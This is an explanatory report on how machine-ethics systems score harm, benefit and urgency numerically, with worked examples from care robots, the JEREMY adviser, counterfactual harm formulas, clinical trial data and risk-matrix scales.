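# Numerical scoring of harm, benefit and urgency in ethical decisions by autonomous systems

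## What the scores are for, and a first example

Numerical scoring is a method in machine ethics, the field in which computer scientists and moral philosophers study how machines should treat people. A designer gives the machine numbers for how much harm and good each possible action would do, and how soon somebody needs help. The machine compares the numbers and picks an action. Researchers have tried or proposed the method for care robots, programs that give medical advice, and driverless cars. Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether harms and benefits of different kinds, falling on different people, can be added together.

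### A refused medicine

Suppose a robot looks after an older woman in her own home. It brings her medication, and she refuses it. As far as anyone can tell, she is capable of making up her own mind. The robot can accept the refusal and log it for a care worker to read later in the week, remind her again after a while, or call a clinician now.

Researchers have worked on versions of this case for about twenty years. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulate a version they call the Medication Dilemma, in which the resident acknowledges the reminder but does not take the medicine. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to Pepper, a humanoid robot, and had it help people take medicine in a laboratory. Pepper starts with a spoken reminder. If more help is needed, it moves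 on to pointing, and finally leads the person to the bottle and talks them through each step. The volunteers were healthy adults and people involved in dementia care, so the study doesn't show how patients would respond.

To choose well, the robot needs estimates of how bad the missed dose would be, how much good the dose would do, and how much time there is. Ramanayake and Nallur use three levels of harm: missing a painkiller does no substantial harm, missing a blood-pressure tablet can cause some health problems, and missing insulin can be fatal. If the dose matters within the hour, a second reminder may use up the time in which a clinician could have helped, but there is time for several reminders if the dose can wait until evening. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010), a computer scientist and a philosopher, describe programming a humanoid robot called Nao to give medication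 reminders. An overseer, typically a physician, enters the hour of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest good the dose could do, and how long the patient has before losing that good.

Ramanayake and Nallur also score the resident's refusal, which surely matters even though it is not a medical fact. On their scale for respecting her autonomy, obeying her instruction scores 1, only recording the missed dose scores 0.5, reporting her to a care worker scores −0.7, and physically restraining her scores −1.

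Numerical scores let a designer write one comparison and apply it as the facts vary. The alternative is to write rules such as "if the medicine is insulin, call", but these multiply with every drug, person and hour of the day. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that fitting a rule-governed driverless car to one region takes nearly 200 rules, ordered in several ways. With scores, the harm score rises as the hours pass, and at some point calling becomes a better choice than waiting, for any medicine whose figures the physician has entered.

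### The terms

A *score* is a number that someone assigns to an action or a person to represent an amount of harm, benefit or urgency, such as 3 for the harm of missing insulin. A *profile* is a set of scores kept separate. For example, calling the clinician about the woman's refused tablet might have the profile "benefit +2, respect for autonomy −1". To combine these into one number, the designer chooses *weights*, which set how much each kind of score counts relative to the others. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives an *aggregate score*. If both weights are 1, the call gets 2 − 1 = +1 and looks worth making. If autonomy has a weight of 3 instead, the same call in the same circumstances gets 2 − 3 = −1 and looks like a mistake.

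Nobody has to take that last step. Ramanayake and Nallur's program never adds autonomy to wellbeing; it checks each against its own threshold.

*Expected value* is the usual way of dealing with uncertainty. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A treatment with a 20 per cent chance of adding ten months of life, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of two months, although each patient gains either ten months or none.

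It also matters what kind of number a score is. The Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed the classification that most people still use. On an *ordinal scale* the numbers give only an order. If a painkiller is labelled 1, a blood-pressure tablet 2 and insulin 3, the labels don't make insulin three times as serious as the painkiller. On an *interval scale* differences are comparable but the zero is arbitrary. A patient's temperature rises as much from 37 to 38 °C as from 38 to 39 °C, but 40 °C is not twice as hot as 20 °C. A *ratio scale* has a true zero, so a four-hour delay before treatment is twice as long as a two-hour one. Statisticians have disputed the scheme from the start, and *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, by Velleman and Wilkinson, is one such criticism. The scheme is still useful as a warning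 that adding and multiplying scores assumes more than an order.

### Acting and advising

Some scoring programs control a machine, and others only advise a person who then decides. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) recommends building advisers before machines that act, for practical reasons. An adviser can be limited to selected users and situations. The public will probably accept it more easily because a person still makes the decision. The user can type in facts that would be hard for a machine to gather. Since ethicists do not agree on every case, an adviser can also pass the hard ones back to the user.

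Some researchers go further and would bar machines from acting on their own wherever people disagree about the right action. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that a decision not to act is also a moral decision. The case of the refused medicine supports their objection. A robot that does nothing after the woman says no has in effect accepted her refusal, and if the medicine was insulin, she may die. The closest the robot can come to passing the decision back is to call the clinician, which is itself an option with drawbacks. Caregivers still seem to want robots to have that option. Those who took part in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) did not expect robots to replace human decisions in higher-risk situations, and the study recommends designing robots to notify someone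 when a problem exceeds what they can handle.

### JEREMY

JEREMY, an advisory program written by the Andersons and the computer scientist Chris Armen, is probably the simplest complete scoring program in the field. The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, lists it under a 2004 workshop. It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally.

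The user describes an action, names a person it affects, and makes two rough estimates. One is the amount of pleasure: very pleasurable (+2), somewhat pleasurable (+1), neither (0), somewhat displeasurable (−1) or very displeasurable (−2). The other is the likelihood: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The user does this for every person and every action under consideration. JEREMY then computes, for each action,

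net pleasure = sum over the people affected of (amount × likelihood)

and displays the action with the highest total. If several tie, it displays them all, since the theory treats them as equally correct.

We work through the refused medicine case by hand here, using invented grades. In this example, the tablet is a painkiller, and the people affected are the woman and a nurse on call.

| Action | The woman | The nurse | Total |
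|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | In pain tonight: −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | Unaffected: 0 | −0.8 |
| Remind her again | Takes it, has an easier night: +1 × 0.5 = +0.5 | Unaffected: 0 | +0.5 |
| Call the nurse | Gets a drug that suits her better: +2 × 0.5 = +1.0 | Has to break off other work: −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | +0.2 |

JEREMY would recommend reminding her again, but changing one answer on a three-point menu is enough to change that advice. If the user thinks the nurse is only "somewhat likely" to mind the interruption, the call scores 1.0 − 0.5 = +0.5 and ties with the reminder. If the user keeps the original answer about the nurse but thinks the better drug is "very likely", the call scores 1.6 − 0.8 = +0.8, which is higher than the reminder.

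The totals are also not quite expected values. JEREMY takes one amount and one likelihood per person for each action, so the sum leaves out the 0.5 chance that she refuses again after the reminder and has the bad night. Scoring that outcome at −0.8, as in the top row, would lower the reminder's total to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = +0.1, and the same correction would lower the call's total to −0.2. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the actions in this example, but it could in others.

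It is more troubling that the table has no column for the woman's refusal, which affects the result only if the user records how much a second reminder would annoy her. The table also has no column for urgency, so a painkiller that can wait until bedtime and one she needs in ten minutes would be scored the same way.

The method goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) measured a pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, tendency to be followed by more of the same, freedom from sensations of the opposite kind, and the number of people it reaches. He weighed total pleasures against total pains for each person, then added up the balances. Anderson and colleagues use his phrase for this procedure, "moral arithmetic". JEREMY uses only intensity, certainty and the number of people,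 so it omits nearness in time, the closest of Bentham's measures to urgency. Bentham did not expect anyone to follow the procedure strictly before every moral judgement.

JEREMY's makers soon replaced its hedonistic act utilitarianism with a theory of several *prima facie duties*, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them in the case at hand. In their view, a good ethical theory should be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and utilitarianism meets all but the last of these requirements. They object that it allows violating one person's rights whenever the total comes out high enough, so it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Their next adviser, MedEthEx, still grades each duty from −2 to +2, but keeps the grades separate as a profile instead of adding them into a single sum.

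### The case for scoring and the case against

One argument for scoring is consistency, since a program given the same inputs returns the same answer. Anderson and colleagues add that a program can do the arithmetic strictly where a person would estimate, can be impartial, and can consider every possible action. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, points out that waiting for human decisions after a large accident could slow rescue and treatment. But the better argument is probably that scores make a designer's assumptions visible. *Ethics2vec* (2025) starts from the premise that every automatic agent already minimises a weighted combination of losses, whether or not anyone wrote the weights down, and that its user typically doesn't know what they are. For example, Gangaraju and colleagues wrote Pepper's prompts to cope with a reluctant user and keep that user motivated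 to finish the task. The prompts therefore give weight to the dose over the refusal, but a clinician cannot look that weight up. A table of scores would at least let the clinician find the entry and object to it.

One objection is that the numbers look more exact than they are. JEREMY's 0.8 means only "very likely", yet the program will rank two actions on a difference of 0.1. Small errors can also have large effects. Nallur describes a robot whose programmers turned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into penalties of different sizes, and warns that a typing error which still ran as valid code could completely reverse the robot's priorities. Another objection is that adding scores together hides distinctions. A total of +0.2 might be a small benefit to one person with no harm to anybody, or a grave harm to one person, just outweighed by gains to others. *Philosophy-informed Machine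 Learning* (2025) gives the philosophers' extreme case, the "utility monster", a being that benefits so enormously that simple addition would justify sacrificing many people for it. The same work reports that such problems have led researchers to move from single-number rewards towards more structured descriptions of value. A profile is one such description. It preserves the distinctions, but someone still has to decide which score prevails when they conflict.

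### The order of the steps

A designer has to take the steps roughly in order, because each depends on the ones before. The first is to define what counts as a harm, a benefit or an urgent need, and compared with what. In the table above, "pain tonight" is a harm only by comparison with a night on the drug. The designer then chooses a scale and replaces the invented figures with clinical estimates. After that, the designer can weigh harm and benefit against one patient's refusal. Ranking several patients for a scarce treatment is harder, since it requires comparing one person's loss with another's. Cases in which a machine would harm one person, or put that person at risk, to benefit others are harder still. The designer also needs a source for the weights, usually human judgement, and must test the finished system against cases that weren't used to set them.

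## Defining harm, benefit and urgency before scoring them

A harm score measures the difference between how a person ends up and some other state, called the *baseline*. Two people who choose different baselines can score the same event differently without either making a mistake.

Suppose that on another evening the woman from the earlier example accepts her painkiller. At eight o'clock her wellbeing is 6 out of 10. Her pain is getting worse, and without medicine she would be at 4 by midnight. The prescribed dose would bring her to 7. Because of a fault, the robot hands her half the dose, and at midnight she is at 5.

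| Baseline | Wellbeing at the baseline | Score for the half dose |
|---|---|---|
| How she was before | 6 | 5 − 6 = −1, a harm |
| How she would have been without the action | 4 | 5 − 4 = +1, a benefit |
| What the robot owed her (the full dose) | 7 | 5 − 7 = −2, a larger harm |

Her earlier state is the easiest baseline for a robot to measure, but using it counts every decline as a harm, even one with natural causes. Comparing her with how she would have been without the robot isolates what the robot changed. Comparing her with how she would have been after the full dose matches the complaint her family would probably make, but the designer has to decide what the robot owes her before measuring anything.

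Some philosophers try to define harm without a baseline. Elizabeth Harman counts causing someone pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death as harming them. Richens, Beard and Thompson object in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though owning half a jackpot is not a bad state.

### The counterfactual account and its two troubles

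The most widely accepted definition, the *counterfactual comparative account*, uses the middle row of the table. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

One problem is preemption, where the loss would have happened anyway. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so on this account the heart attack did him no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that mistakes a refugee camp for a rebel one and bombs it just before the rebels would have killed everyone there. The drone's harm score would be zero because the refugees would have died anyway.

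The other problem is that the account treats a failure to benefit someone as a harm. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman harmed him, which sounds wrong. This matters a good deal for a care robot, because it could nearly always have done something more for somebody. Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Beckers and colleagues reply that people can get by on an informal understanding of harm, but an automated system has no such understanding and needs a definition.

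### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. The designer first chooses a *default action*, such as giving no treatment. For a patient who received action *a* and had outcome *y*, the formula takes each outcome *y\** that the default might have produced, and counts how much better it would have been:

harm = sum over *y\** of P(*y\** under the default, given *a* and *y*) × max(0, U(*y\**) − U(*y*))

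P is a probability and U is the *utility*, a number for how good the outcome is for the patient. In the full version, utility can also depend on the action and the patient's circumstances. The max excludes cases where the default would have been worse. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. To score an action in advance, the designer averages over its possible outcomes.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, who live or die as if untreated. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. For every 100 patients, their model gives these figures:

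| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Live, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8. A program that maximises expected utility therefore ranks them equally, although Treatment 2 kills ten people who would have recovered on their own. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Harm and benefit can therefore increase by the same amount without changing an action's expected utility.

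Their remedy scores each action as expected utility − λ × expected harm, where λ (lambda) sets the weight given to expected harm. With λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

They also tried this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They report that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the drug's effect. Utility in that model is symptom relief, so "harm" means worse symptoms than with no drug and excludes side effects.

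Richens and colleagues prove that no program trained on outcomes alone can avoid needless harm in every environment, even if it penalizes deaths after Treatment 2 more heavily. They construct pairs of environments with identical survival rates, in which an action harms more people in one environment than in the other. A program that scores only outcomes ranks the actions identically in both, so it can choose needless harm in one of them. The proof does not establish how often a machine would encounter such environments.

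The choice of default action brings a judgement about what people owe each other into the formula, so the default need not be "do nothing". Suppose a passer-by with no duty to a patient walks on, and a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1 also does nothing. The passer-by's natural default is no treatment, so the harm is 0. The doctor's is Treatment 1, which would have saved 30 of every 100 such patients, so the expected harm is 0.3. The same approach resolves the golf clubs example, because Batman's default is to keep the clubs, while a shop assistant's is to hand over clubs that a customer has paid for.

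To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues offer a version of their definition of harm that counts only some of an action's effects. If Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have, the modeller holds fixed the fact that Eve did not rob him, so Alice's theft counts as a harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to choose which effects count can tailor the result.

### A default level instead of a default action

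Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default level of utility. An action harms a person if the outcome is below that level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, the modeller changes the action while holding some other facts at their actual values. Batman's heart attack passes this test because, if we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack. Whether Robin is harmed by not receiving the golf clubs depends on the default. He is not below it if he had no reason to expect them, but he is if he is Batman's caddy and has received a new set every season. Similarly, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but perhaps not in much of Europe.

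Their main example is a driverless car that detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. The system assumes that its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Suppose that being uninjured is worth 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the stationary car 0. With a default of 1, the car harmed Bob, because he would have been uninjured had it not hit the fence, holding fixed that he did not hit the other car. It did not *strictly* harm him, because the actual alternative was hitting the stationary car. Bob disagrees because he thinks the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, the harm was strict. The definition shows that the dispute is about which options the car had, but doesn't settle it.

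Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, give the amount as

harm = min(default utility, utility of the better outcome) − utility of the actual outcome,

taking the largest figure over all the alternatives, and 0 if the action caused no such loss. Bob's harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the default action is "do not steer away", and all the effects count, Richens and colleagues' formula instead gives a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.5.

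The two methods also disagree about the treatments. With a cure as the default, Beckers and colleagues score Treatment 2 at 0.2, because it caused every death among those who took it. They score Treatment 1 at 0.16, because 20 per cent of its patients die and Treatment 2 would have saved 80 per cent of those. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would call Treatment 1 less effective for these patients, not harmful. This seems to match how people talk about medicines.

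Beckers and colleagues object that if leaving patients untreated is the default, it harms nobody, so a program that minimises harm would choose it over Treatment 2. But Richens and colleagues don't minimise harm alone. On their formula, leaving patients untreated scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the objection holds only if λ is above 3.

The choice of default level can change a decision even when the facts stay the same. *Quantifying Harm* gives another example, in which a medicine keeps a patient stable, at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures (1) or kills (0). Suppose the risk of death is 10 per cent and harm is measured as the shortfall from the default. If the default is full health, the medicine's harm is 0.5 and the surgery's is 0.1, so surgery does less harm. If the patient has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine's harm is 0 and the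 surgery's is 0.05, so the medicine does less harm. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, but it means that a machine's harm score can't be interpreted unless the designer records the default with it.

### What trial data can show

All these figures depend on what would have happened to the same patient under a different action, which nobody can observe. A randomised trial shows what share of patients survive in each group, but not which treated patients would have survived without treatment.

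*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) therefore distinguishes counterfactual harm from *interventionist harm*, which occurs when a patient gets a treatment with a worse expected outcome than the alternative for people with the same known features. An ideal trial measures interventionist harm directly. By this definition, neither of the two treatments harms anyone compared with no treatment.

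A trial of either treatment would show that 50 per cent of patients survive without it and 80 per cent with it. The share it harms could then be anything from 0 per cent, if everyone who died on the drug would have died anyway, to 20 per cent, if they would all have lived without it. The figures of 0 and 10 per cent come from assumptions about how the drugs work, including that an allergy to Treatment 2 is unrelated to a patient's natural resistance to the disease.

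One reply is to accept a range of values. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that when the data fit several values, the analyst reports the interval that must contain the true one, and further assumptions can narrow it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) applies this method separately to the harm a treatment does directly and the harm it does through an intermediate step. Richens and colleagues suggest using the top of the range as the harm score when the causal model is unknown. This is cautious, but it gives both treatments 0.8 − 0.2λ, so they tie again.

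To break the tie, someone has to add an assumption, such as that Treatment 1 never leaves a patient worse off. Knowledge of how the drug works might support this, but Sawant and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Harm* that no experiment can test such assumptions directly, and without them the ranges soon become uninformative.

Others add records of patients who chose their own treatment. In an example from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, the trial alone is compatible with no harm to men, but the trial and records together imply that at least 21 per cent of men would die with the drug and live without it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, show that an analyst can find the same harm with ordinary averages by grouping the men according to the treatment they would have chosen. The drug cuts the death rate by 70 percentage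 points among those who would have taken it and raises it by 70 points among those who would not. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that the two approaches always give the same answer about whether the data reveal any harm. This does not settle how much harm there is or how much it should count.

Sawant and Stensrud also found a problem that arises with three or more options. They invent three ways to treat latent tuberculosis, which has not yet become active:

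| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

The outcomes are ranked from worst to best as death, extensive resistance, lesser resistance, latent disease, and the two kinds of recovery. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on none. A program that always switched to an option that helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore move from no antibiotics to strong ones and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no antibiotics.

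The count gives small and large losses equal weight, and its baseline changes with each comparison. Using one baseline for all the options removes the cycle, since each option then gets a single number. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which cannot produce a cycle either. But they show that different utility functions that rank the outcomes the same way can rank the three options in any order.

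### Whether harm should weigh more than an equal benefit

Many people read "first, do no harm" as giving harm extra weight, so that killing a patient who would have recovered is worse than failing to save one who would have died. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1, though they cite no evidence for this. Both treatments save the same number of people, so using the extra weight as a tie-breaker does not reduce the number saved.

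Giving harm extra weight leads to more deaths when the options are not tied. Suppose only Treatment 2 is available, and it saves 40 in every 100 patients but kills 10 who would have lived. If harm counts five times as much as benefit, the total is 40 − 5 × 10 = −10, so the program withholds the drug and 30 more in every 100 patients die. Sarvet and Stensrud make this objection in general terms, writing that when the outcome is death and policy-makers optimise such scores, "in general, more people will die". They add that doctors can meet the accepted standard of care while giving a treatment that leaves some patients worse off, so medical ethics does not clearly require the extra weight.

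Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, illustrate this with a forced choice between two revolvers, one with six chambers and one with seven, each holding one bullet. Everyone should choose the seven-chamber gun. If the six-chamber gun is the default and the two results are independent, switching harms someone who would have survived the first gun but is killed by the second, with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. It benefits someone in the opposite position, with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. If harm weighs more than 1.2 times as much as benefit, the score favours the more dangerous gun.

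One of their solutions is to treat what would have happened to each person as a matter of chance rather than a settled fact. The spin of the cylinder is random, so each gun offers a chance of survival, and the designer scores those chances before comparing the guns. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also drops the assumption that every outcome has a determining cause, as a compromise between Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid, a long-standing critic of individual counterfactuals.

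*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends unequal weights by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. Suppose 86 per cent of arrested people would avoid rearrest under cash bail, and 83 per cent if released without it. Preferring release no longer looks absurd. The paper accepts that unequal weights make little sense for the revolvers, but argues that they can be reasonable when the decision itself imposes a burden. That is a fair reply, although a designer could also count the burden of bail as a separate harm and keep the weights equal.

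*Quantifying Harm* proposes a different asymmetry, with separate defaults for harm and benefit. If guests at a child's party usually bring a gift worth $15 to $20, a cheaper gift counts as a harm, a more expensive one counts as a benefit, and one within that range counts as neither. With these defaults, a care robot would not score small variations in ordinary service as harm or benefit.

### Three things people call urgency

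"Urgent" can mean that little time is left before an irreversible loss, that a person is in a bad state now, or that a person has a strong moral claim to help. These often occur together, but not always.

| Person | Time left | Present state | Claim to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has missed insulin, still feels well | Hours | Good | Strong |
| Has had severe joint pain for years | No deadline | Bad | Strong |
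| Wants concert tickets before sales close | Ten minutes | Good | Weak |

A robot that ranked requests only by time left would order the tickets first, while one that ranked them by present state would leave the insulin until last or nearly last.

The moral sense of urgency comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's paper "Preference and Urgency" (1975). Scanlon argues that the strength of a claim on other people does not depend simply on how much the claimant wants something. A man might be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but that does not make his claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help getting enough to eat. Judging urgency in this sense requires a standard of what matters in life that does not simply follow each person's tastes.

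Any score built on preferences can rank what a person wants above what they need. Richens and colleagues define utility by what the user prefers, so a devoted monument-builder could get a higher benefit score from stone than from food. Preferences may be the right guide when a robot serves one person who can decide for herself, but they are a worse guide when two people want its help at once. In this report, *urgency* means the time left to act, and *severity* means how bad a person's present state is.

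### Counting one fact twice

A designer who scores severity and urgency separately can easily count the same fact in both. Suppose a robot can reach only one of two residents now, and a nurse has scored the severity and urgency of each resident's condition from 0 to 10. Under the scoring rules, nurses add 3 points to the severity score if a resident is likely to get much worse within the hour, which also raises the urgency score.

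| | Severity | Urgency | Total | Total without the extra 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | 4 + 3 = 7 | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| Resident B | 8 | 5 | 13 | 13 |

The robot goes to A only because A's rapid decline counts under both headings. A third score for the strength of each claim would worsen this double counting if the nurse based it on severity and time left.

Harm and benefit can overlap in the same way. The Andersons' medication robot needs a figure for each, but for a painkiller, the harm of going without it and the benefit of taking it may be the same difference in pain. A program that scored each at 2 and added them would count that difference as 4 instead of 2. Richens and colleagues' formula avoids this by comparing each outcome with a single baseline and recording the difference as either a harm or a benefit.

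One remedy is to multiply severity and urgency instead of adding them. The expected loss from waiting is the size of the loss times the chance that it happens before help can next arrive, so the time left affects the result only through that chance. If A has an 80 per cent chance of losing 4 points of wellbeing within the hour, and B has a 50 per cent chance of losing 8, the expected loss from waiting is 3.2 points for A and 4.0 for B.

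One fact can correctly affect two scores if it involves two separate losses. An infected foot, for example, may hurt now and also threaten the leg by morning. To check for double counting, a designer can change one fact, such as how fast the infection is spreading, see which scores change, and ask whether each of them reflects a loss that no other score includes.

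## Choosing a scale and the arithmetic it permits

In the last example, Resident B had the larger expected loss because half of 8 points is more than 80 per cent of 4 points. That multiplication assumes that losing 8 points is twice as bad as losing 4. If whoever chose the figures meant only that B's loss would be worse, 6 would have served as well as 8. B's expected loss would then be 3.0 points, less than A's 3.2, and the robot should go to A.

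### The relabelling test

A relabelling replaces the numbers on a scale with others without losing any information the scale carried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* sets out which relabellings each type of scale permits.

| Scale | Permitted relabelling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Grades 1, 2, 3 become 1, 2, 40 |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, then add a constant | Celsius to Fahrenheit |
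| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Inches to centimetres |

A conclusion drawn from scores is meaningful only if it holds under every relabelling of the scores that the scale permits. Stevens used this test to decide which statistics suit which scale.

Suppose a robot has a free hour with one resident. It can either lead her through the exercises that keep her walking, which is a large benefit, or do her three small favours.

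| Labels | Exercises | Three favours | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small = 1, large = 2 | 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Favours |
| Small = 1, large = 4 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Exercises |

Both sets of labels keep the same order, so neither answer is meaningful on an ordinal scale. An interval scale is not enough either, because if the spacing in the second row is right but the zero is arbitrary, adding 1 to every score is permitted, and the totals become 5 for the exercises and 6 for the favours. Comparing one benefit with three requires a true zero. Harm and benefit scores have one, because a person who ends up exactly at the baseline has been neither harmed nor helped. The more common problem is that the spacing between the grades is unknown.

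Comparing options by expected value doesn't require a true zero, provided the designer lists every possible outcome. The probabilities for each option then add up to 1, so adding a constant to every score changes every option's expected value by the same amount. JEREMY lists only one outcome per person for each action, so it needs a true zero.

On an ordinal scale, relabelling the grades without changing their order can change which group has the higher average. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* describes an example in which relabelling the grades 1 to 5 as 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200 reverses the ranking of two groups. Two groups of three people, one graded 4, 4 and 4 and the other 5, 4 and 1, would fit the paper's figures. The first group has the higher average on the original labels (4 against 3.3) but the lower average on the new ones (100 against 101). Both groups have a median of 4, and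 their medians stay equal under any such relabelling.

Stevens conceded that such averages often lead to useful results, and he did not want to ban them. He also said that the error depends on how unequal the steps between grades are. A designer who doesn't know the spacing can run the program with several sets of numbers that keep the grades in the same order. If the recommended action changes, the grades alone are not enough to decide the case. This check is easy to run on any program that does arithmetic on grades, including MedEthEx.

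Comparisons alone can also establish the spacing. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to construct scales for two attributes by observing their joint effect, a method called conjoint measurement. Suppose patients judge mild pain with strong nausea to be exactly as bad as moderate pain with slight nausea. They also judge moderate pain with strong nausea to be exactly as bad as severe pain with slight nausea. Each step up in pain then offsets the same change in nausea, so the two steps are equal. This works only if the two symptoms contribute separately to how bad the patient's state is. It fails if, for example, nausea matters more to people already in severe pain.

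### Risk scores in safety engineering

Safety engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis, in which they grade each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three grades to get a *risk priority number*. A rare fatal fault might get 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 and a common nuisance 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which would give them equal priority. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that the severity scale combines several kinds of effect, from annoyance to a failure of safety, and that a fault which is easier to detect gets a lower number even though the hazard is no smaller.

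Krisper gives an example in which multiplying grades reverses the true order. A car and a plane both leak oil. A leak of up to a litre gets an impact grade of 2, and a leak of over ten litres gets 4. Weekly leaks get a frequency grade of 3, and yearly leaks get 1.

| | Leak | Impact × frequency | Litres a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Half a litre a week | 2 × 3 = 6 | 26 |
| Plane | 100 litres every six months | 4 × 1 = 4 | 200 |

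The car gets the higher score although the plane leaks nearly eight times as much. Raising the plane's frequency grade to 2 would give it a score of 8, which corrects the order but still makes the two leaks look similar.

A *risk matrix* replaces the multiplication with a table, in which engineers look up a priority level for each combination of frequency and severity. Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that if two hazards are picked at random, a typical matrix may give a clear and correct ranking for fewer than one pair in ten. When the more severe hazards are less frequent, a matrix's rankings can be worse than random.

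A table with two grades on each side shows why. Suppose probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 are graded high. A hazard has low priority if both grades are low and medium priority if one is high. A hazard with probability 0.4 and loss 0.35 then has low priority and an expected loss of 0.14, while one with probability 0.1 and loss 0.65 has medium priority and an expected loss of 0.065. If loss always equals 0.75 minus probability, every low-priority hazard has a larger expected loss than every medium-priority one, so reversing the table's advice would work better than following it. This inverse relation between probability and loss is a concern in care, where minor mishaps are usually more common than grave ones.

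The direction of the numbering matters too. In a review of 30 oil-industry papers that used risk matrices, the Society of Petroleum Engineers reports that some users give the worst hazards high scores while others give them low ones, and that this choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose 5 is the worst grade for both severity and likelihood. A hazard with severity 5 and likelihood 1 has a product of 5, and one with severity 3 and likelihood 2 has a product of 6, so the second looks worse. If the scales are reversed so that 1 is the worst grade, the products become 1 × 5 = 5 and 3 × 4 = 12. A low product now means a high risk, so the first looks worse.

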